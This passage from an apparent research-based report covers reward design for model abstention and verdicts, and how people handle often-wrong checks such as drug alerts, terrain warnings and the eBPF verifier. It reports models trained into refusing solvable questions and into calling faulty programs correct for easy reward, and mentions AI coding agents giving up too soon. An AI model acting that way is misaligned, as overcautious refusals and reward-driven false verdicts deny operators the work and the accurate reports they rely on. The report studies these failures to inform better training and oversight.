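The opposite failure occurred on open-ended mathematics problems. Granite almost never output "I don't know" before training, so reinforcement learning had almost no abstentions to reinforce, and the abstention rate stayed at zero. In a second attempt, Jha and colleagues showed it examples of abstaining before starting reinforcement learning. After that training, it abstained on 44% of problems when the reward for abstaining was −0.5 and on 96% when the reward was 0.

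*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) reports a similar jump. With the same scores for right and wrong answers, raising the reward for abstaining from −1 to −0.9 moves the break-even confidence only from 0% to 5%. But the share of questions that the models answered fell abruptly, and further increases up to 0 had little additional effect. Adjusting the reward is therefore a poor way to control how often a model abstains.

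Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*. If a model answers with probability $a$, the training signal for changing that probability is proportional to $a(1-a)$. This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time but only about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time. The same factor weakens the standard penalty meant to keep the model close to its original behaviour. A model that has nearly stopped answering therefore gets almost no training signal to start again, even on questions it can solve. As the model stops answering, its average score rises from below zero towards zero, so the training curve looks like progress.

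The proof covers simplified models and requires, among other conditions, that answering every question loses points on average. It doesn't apply to ordinary language models, for which the evidence is experimental. In tests on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the scoring rule led the model to stop answering questions it could still solve within ten steps of training. In a single run, a model with seven billion parameters also stopped answering but later began to recover.

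Rescaling scores within each group of attempts, a common practice, can also change the incentive. When answers are rare, a group usually contains at most one, and rescaling removes the effect of the penalty's size. An operator might set the penalty at 4.5 so that the model answers only when it is at least 82% sure, but end up training it to answer when it is at least 50% sure.

### Paying too much for the honest verdict

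*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studied models that judge whether a program is correct. A model received a fixed reward for answering "correct", without any check, but was rewarded for answering "buggy" only if it also gave an input on which the program failed. Before training, two small models found such an input in just over 70% of their attempts, so the reward for "buggy" had to be about 1.4 times the reward for "correct" to match it on average.

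If the reward for answering "buggy" is below the break-even amount, training tends to teach the model to call faulty programs correct. But when the reward was three times the break-even amount, the models overused "buggy" and called only 45% and 52% of correct programs correct. At twice the break-even amount, they recognized correct programs about as often as before training.

The researchers also compared a real check with a lottery that gave the same average reward at the start of training but ignored the quality of the evidence. In a logic task, the model had to say whether a conclusion follows from given facts, and the reward for the checkable verdict was set at 95% of break-even. In all four runs with the lottery, the model ended up almost never giving that verdict. In all four runs with the check, its use of the verdict fell at first, then recovered to 68–85% of the cases in which the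 verdict was right. Unlike the lottery, the check gave more reward as the model's proofs improved.

Bottman and Oblomkov therefore suggest starting with a large reward and reducing it once the model succeeds more often. On a harder version of the logic task, three runs with this schedule stayed at 67% or above at a reward level where runs without the schedule fell to 4–15% and ended no higher than 47%. The models had at most about four billion parameters, so the right amounts for a large model may differ, but an operator can measure the success rate that determines the break-even point.

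### Choosing the reward for a refusal

*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) treats the reward for abstaining, $r$, as the value of the fallback. If handing a question to the fallback is worth a fifth as much as a right answer, $r$ should be 0.2. A higher reward would teach the model to give up on questions it should attempt. *TIAR* (2026) points out that the common scores of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining set the break-even confidence at 50%, however hard the questions are.

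The operator also needs a way to notice unnecessary refusals. *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports that without a penalty for abstaining on answerable questions, accuracy on those questions dropped sharply. Adding the penalty restored much of the lost accuracy, and the model still refused unanswerable questions well. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) instead lowers the reward during training when the model refuses too often and raises it when the model refuses too rarely.

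Both methods require knowing, or estimating, which questions the model could have answered. Operators of sound verifiers can do this conveniently by building problems around a certificate chosen in advance, as in the example with prime factors. Every such problem has a proof that the verifier accepts, so a refusal reflects a limit of the model rather than the verifier. The experiments on abstention didn't include such problems, and most of them scored answers against a stored key instead of using a verifier with a soundness proof.

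Che and colleagues recommend against rewarding abstention. Their model answers every question in training and reports a confidence $c$. Its reward is $1-(1-c)^2$ if the answer is right and $1-c^2$ if it is wrong. For a model with a 70% chance of being right, reporting 70% earns 0.79 on average, reporting 100% earns 0.70, and reporting 0% earns 0.30, so honest reporting earns the most. In their small-scale experiments, this training raised accuracy, the share of questions answered and the reliability of the reported confidence.

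With a verifier, the model could instead output an estimate of its chance of acceptance, and the operator could score that estimate against the verifier's verdict. The operator could then send questions with low estimates straight to the fallback, and adjust the cut-off whenever the fallback became cheaper or busier, without retraining the model.

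## How people respond to a verifier that is often wrong

Hospitals, airlines and software companies have used automatic checks for decades, and many of them mostly flag things that are fine. People then override the check, switch it off, find a way around it, or change their work until it passes. Only changing the work keeps the check's protection.

### Alerts for doctors

When a doctor orders a drug on a computer, the hospital's software may warn of an allergy, a wrong dose or a dangerous combination with another drug. The doctor can usually override the warning and carry on. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviews 44 studies of warnings about drug combinations and estimates an overall override rate of 79.8%. Rates in individual studies ran from 55.4% to 95.7%.

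Many medication alerts don't matter for the patient concerned. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* reports that only 28 of the 382 alerts reviewed (7.3%) were clinically relevant. The researchers chose 20 medications whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the relevant share of all alerts was probably higher.

An override rate doesn't show how many alerts are false. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, most of which had experts judge whether overrides were justified. In one, by Nanji and colleagues, clinicians treating outpatients overrode 77% of allergy alerts and 60% of alerts about drug combinations. The experts approved 92% of the allergy overrides but only 12% of those for drug combinations. A hospital that tracked only override rates would have worried more about the allergy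 alerts. All five of the reviewed studies that examined harm to patients linked inappropriate overrides to more adverse drug effects.

The number of alerts may be part of the problem. In two Saudi hospitals, the software produced 323 alerts for every 100 medications ordered for inpatients, according to *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*. Staff overrode 95% of all alerts. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that overriding can become a habit, so that clinicians also miss alerts that could prevent harm.

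Hospitals can make an alert harder to dismiss, but doing so can delay treatment. Penn Medicine reports a trial that randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians to a "nearly hard stop" or to the hospitals' existing procedure, in which a pharmacist intervened. The alert warned about combining warfarin, a blood thinner, with an antibiotic that strengthens its effect. Clinicians did not reorder the drug after 57.2% of alerts with the hard stop, compared with 13.5% under the existing procedure. The review board ended the trial after six months because the stop had delayed treatment for four patients.

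### Barcode checks at the bedside

Many hospitals require nurses to scan barcodes on the patient's wristband and the medication, which software then checks against the doctor's order. Koppel (2008) identified 31 causes of workarounds in such systems, including damaged or missing barcodes, faulty scanners, failing batteries, unreliable wireless connections and emergencies. The researchers observed and interviewed staff and examined override logs (AHRQ PSNet, *Workarounds to barcode medication administration systems*, 2011). Their data covered five hospitals and nearly 308,000 medication administrations (Today's Hospitalist, *Study finds big gaps in barcode safety*). Nurses overrode alerts for 10.3% of medications. This is a share of all medications, while the 79.8% for prescribing alerts is a share of alerts, so the two figures aren't comparable.

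Most of these causes are unrelated to whether the medication is right. A failed scan of a torn label, for example, doesn't show whether the medication is right or wrong. But a nurse who skips the scan also loses its protection when the medication is wrong. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* uses disguised observation of nurses in four Dutch hospitals between 2014 and 2016. In its main analysis, the odds of a medication error were about three times as high when the nurse used a workaround. Difficult situations that cause both workarounds and errors may explain part of that difference.

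The problem has persisted. Patient Safety Solutions' *Barcoding Better Not So Fast* (2021) summarizes a Norwegian study in which researchers watched 44 nurses give 884 medications. The nurses did not follow the hospital's scanning policy in more than half of the observations.

### Terrain warnings

On October 2, 2016, a small passenger plane hit a mountain ridge near Togiak, Alaska, killing both pilots and their only passenger. The plane had a system that warns pilots when they fly too close to the ground. During cruise, it sounded whenever the clearance fell below 700 feet. But the airline, Hageland Aviation, could legally fly as low as 500 feet in good visibility, and often did.

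The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) simulated the flight and found that the warnings would have sounded almost continuously. The NTSB's *Collision with Terrain* (2018) concludes that the crew had probably switched them off for most or all of the flight. The crew of a second Hageland plane on a similar route that day had also switched off their warnings. Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman, said of the practice, "I don't think these pilots really had a choice," according to iNFOnews.

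Hageland's managers accepted this practice as long as pilots could see the terrain. It became dangerous when the weather changed, because the warnings stayed off until someone pressed the switch again. A bright lamp showed that they were off, but the NTSB suspected that pilots who routinely used the switch stopped noticing the lamp. The main cause of the crash was the pilots' decision to fly on in worsening visibility, and Flight Safety Foundation lists the routine use of the switch among the contributing factors. The NTSB names four other crashes in Alaska since 2010 in which pilots had switched off the warnings.

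The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) steers a fighter jet away from the ground when a crash is imminent. One of its main requirements is "Do Not Interfere". The FAA VAIL Project explains that pilots switch off any automatic system that constantly interrupts normal flying, and so lose its protection. Auto GCAS therefore takes control only after an alert pilot would have reacted, according to Aviation Today (2018).

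The US Air Force has used the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on F-16s since September 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Flying an undamaged plane into the ground causes 75% of pilot deaths in F-16s, and the laboratory says the system can prevent 98% of such crashes. None of these figures measure how often the system intervenes when it shouldn't. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* (2025) evaluates both protection and nuisance in a similar system that NASA designed, tuned for a general aviation aeroplane.

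### Warnings about code

Static analysers search a program's code for likely faults without running it. *On Improving the Adoption, Usability, and Retention of Static Application Security Testing* (2026) surveyed papers on analysers that look for security flaws. More than two-thirds of the papers mentioned false alarms as a problem for developers, nearly twice as many as mentioned any other problem.

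At the Chinese technology company Tencent, 328 of 433 bug alarms (76%) were false, according to *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026). The share rises above 90% counting alarms that the researchers discarded for lack of the surrounding code. Inspecting an alarm takes 10 to 20 minutes. At a 76% false alarm rate, developers therefore spend 41 to 82 minutes inspecting alarms for each real bug they find. At 90%, they spend 100 to 200 minutes.

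Tencent's developers still take the alarms seriously because inspecting them is part of the company's code review. So there is no fixed false-alarm rate at which people stop paying attention. Their attention also depends on how much harm a missed bug would do and whether they are given time to look. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026), a review of research, describes a survey in which Microsoft developers said they would accept some missed bugs in return for far fewer false alarms. The review also reports that developers fix more of the problems when a warning gives them enough context to understand it.

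Developers can usually silence a warning by adding a note to the code or an entry to an ignore list. *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* (2026) lists false alarms, vague messages, badly configured tools and code written by others among the common reasons for doing so. *Quieting the Static* (2023) notes that some of these methods exclude whole sections of code from analysis, which also hides any real faults there.

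### A verifier that developers cannot dismiss

eBPF lets people run small programs inside the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, where a mistake could crash the machine. A verifier must prove that each program is safe before the kernel loads it, for example that the program never writes outside its own memory. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives an example of a safe program that this verifier rejects.

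The program writes two blocks of data into a space of 800 bytes. The first block takes up $u$ bytes. The second starts at byte $u$ and can be at most $800-u$ bytes long, so it can never go past byte 800. But the verifier records only that the second block's starting point and length are each between 0 and 800. It adds the two upper limits, calculates that the write could reach byte 1,600, and rejects the program.

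Developers cannot override the eBPF verifier when it rejects a program. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex*, found 72 code changes in popular eBPF projects that developers had made because the verifier rejected a safe program. In 27 of them, the developers split a program into smaller ones or simplified it to stay within the verifier's limits on complexity. One project that needed two programs ended up with seven. In another 22 changes, developers got the compiler to produce code that the verifier would accept, and in 15 they restructured the program to make its safety easier to prove.

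Jia and colleagues call these changes workarounds, but the verifier still checks each new version in full and accepts only those it can prove safe. Users keep the guarantee, but developers end up with code that is harder to maintain and sometimes slower.

Most rejections may be justified. Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections*, reproduced 235 rejections from forums, bug reports and kernel tests, and attributed 191 (81%) to mistakes in the program. The other 44 programs were correct as written. Zheng and colleagues sorted the cases by whether the fix changed the source code. Developers often change the source of safe programs too, as the 72 cases show, so the true share of false rejections could be higher than 19%.

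The verifier's error messages also waste developers' time. One message covered nine kinds of mistake. When Zheng and colleagues replaced the raw log with a report of where the program had lost the required proof, the language model Qwen3.6 27B repaired 38 of 75 programs on the first attempt, up from 22.

### Steps marked as assumed

Some strict systems let people leave a gap if they label it. In Lean, the keyword "sorry" stands in for a missing proof. Lean accepts the step with a warning, and a command lists every assumption a finished theorem depends on. The programming language Rust lets developers mark a section of code as "unsafe", which switches off some of the compiler's memory checks there.

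The guarantee then depends on the unchecked parts. A theorem with one "sorry" is true if the assumed step is true, and a reviewer knows which step to examine. The terrain switch, by contrast, silenced every warning, including those about mountains the crew hadn't yet seen. Operators can also forbid unchecked parts. Rex, which Jia and colleagues built as an alternative to the eBPF verifier, doesn't allow unsafe Rust in the programs it loads, but its own trusted code and the Rust compiler must still be correct.

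### Which of these checks were sound

| Check | Sound in the strict sense? | Typical false rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribing alerts | No | The risk does not matter for this patient |
| Barcode scans | Only if each label is on the right patient or drug | A label or scanner fails |
| Terrain warnings | No | The pilots can see the ground |
| Auto GCAS | No, by design | The pilot was about to pull up |
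| Most static analysers | No | The program can never reach the suspected fault |
| eBPF verifier | Yes in intention, but it has had bugs | The program is safe but the verifier cannot prove it |
| Lean | Yes, apart from bugs and marked gaps | Nobody has supplied a proof |

A doctor whose order is correct can clear a mistaken alert only by abandoning the order, so overriding the alert is often the right decision. The developer of a safe eBPF program can instead rewrite it until the verifier finds a proof. Bypassing a sound verifier would also give up a guarantee that covers every input, whereas dismissing an alert gives up only a useful hint, because a prescription that raises no alert may still be unsafe.

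High override rates in hospitals are therefore weak evidence about how people would treat a sound verifier. But they do show that people often dismiss a check when it is often wrong and dismissing it takes one click. Users who see only the word "rejected" may not know which kind of check they are dealing with.

### Rules for an operator

An operator can set and publish a limit on the share of right answers that the verifier may reject. At Hageland, anyone who compared the two altitudes could have predicted the constant false warnings before the first flight, but no one was obliged to act on them because no limit had been set. Override counts can mislead, so people have to measure the share by checking a sample of rejected answers by other means. Suppose a verifier that accepts no wrong answers rejects 400 of 10,000 answers, and an audit of 100 rejections finds that 65 were right. The verifier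 is then rejecting about 2.6% of right answers (margin of error 2.3% to 3.0%), so auditing 100 rejections is enough to show that it has exceeded a limit of 2%.

The operator must meet the limit without accepting more wrong answers. With a sound verifier, it can do this by training the model to write better proofs or by extending the range of proofs that the verifier accepts. US regulators, in contrast, lowered the warning altitude to 500 feet for new models of the equipment in Hageland's plane, which removes the conflict with the legal minimum but means the warning comes 200 feet closer to the ground.

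People also need a quick and legitimate way to appeal. The four delayed patients in the warfarin trial and the emergencies on Koppel's list show why it has to be quick. *bpf* (Sun, 2025), a proposal to Linux's developers, describes an appeal that does not weaken the verifier. When the eBPF verifier can't prove a program safe, it sends the unproven claim to a powerful solver outside the kernel. The solver returns a proof, and a small checker inside the kernel examines it. For the program with the 800-byte space, the proof takes 33 steps to establish that $u+(800-u)=800$. In Sun's tests, 403 of 512 previously rejected programs passed.

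Where an operator allows overrides, each one should cover a single case, leave a record and expire. The NTSB recommended that terrain warnings not stay off indefinitely if the pilot forgets to turn them back on. One Hageland pilot thought she might have boarded a plane in which someone else had left them off. Hageland added a reminder to its landing checklist after the crash, but the NTSB considered an automatic reset safer than relying on memory. Entries on an analyser's ignore list can also persist long after the code around them has changed.

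A record of overrides is of little use unless its entries are informative and somebody reads them. The two Saudi hospitals had no reason on file for 37.7% of overrides. When doctors do give a reason, it is most often some version of "will monitor", and O'Sullivan and colleagues learned little from such entries about why alerts fail. A reviewer needs to know what the person checked instead, and should report recurring causes to whoever maintains the verifier.

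Production targets should allow time for waiting on appeals. Suppose a worker has to finish 40 cases in eight hours, and 4% of them need an appeal that takes 30 minutes. Appeals then take 48 minutes, leaving 10% less time for each case unless the worker skips them. The evidence for this rule is mostly indirect. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a review of interviews and observations in hospitals, lists distractions and extra steps among the obstacles to scanning. But Hageland's pilots switched off the warnings even though the NTSB found no sign that the company pressed them to take unnecessary risks. Removing time pressure won't help much if the check itself makes the work unbearable.

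Finally, an operator can repair the verifier so that it accepts more right answers, but each repair may let in wrong ones. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in the proof checker that Sun had proposed, and some of them could have let unsafe programs into the kernel. They wrote a replacement and proved it sound in Lean. In their tests, the replacement accepted every valid certificate that the old checker had accepted, plus 16 that the old one had wrongly rejected, and ran 1.3 times as fast. Developers can add new rules by proving each one separately, without redoing the whole proof.

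Smaller repairs are often supported only by tests. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (2026) presents a change that lets the verifier ignore parts of a program that can never run. The modified verifier accepted five safe programs that the standard one rejected, and still rejected all 1,514 programs in the kernel's tests that it should reject. As with Lean's checkers, such tests can't replace a soundness proof.

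### When the appeal becomes the normal route

An easy appeal may become the route that everyone takes. A hospital study, *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, gives figures for three levels of alert:

| Level of alert | Alerts | Prescriptions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder | 52,146 | 1.0% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 96.9% |

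Pharmacists reserved the mandatory alert level for serious errors, so doctors might have heeded those alerts more often anyway. The warfarin trial avoids this problem because it assigned clinicians at random, and the alert that was harder to get past still stopped far more orders. Similarly, Hageland's pilots came to routinely use a switch meant for a few unusual airports, and some AI coding agents gave up too soon once they had an easy way to ask for help.

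This is a strong argument against appeals that need only a click, but a weak one against Sun's kind, in which the applicant has to supply a proof. Even if every program were appealed this way, a sound checker would still reject every unsafe one, and the only downside would be the extra computing time. An operator should therefore ask the model for better evidence first and involve a person only when it can't provide any.

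Appeals to a person are the hardest to protect. If 97% of rejected answers are right, as they were for the divisor network trained on plain transcripts, a reviewer who approves every appeal without reading it will be right 97% of the time. The operator can detect this by mixing in answers known to be wrong. A reviewer who approves half of these wrong answers has a 3% chance of rejecting all of the first five.

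Hospitals have tried ranking alerts by severity and requiring a written reason for overriding the serious ones, but *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* reports that the evidence so far comes from single-site studies. Only five of the 44 studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed measured patient outcomes. Hospitals therefore know much more about how often doctors override alerts than about which rules make overriding safer.
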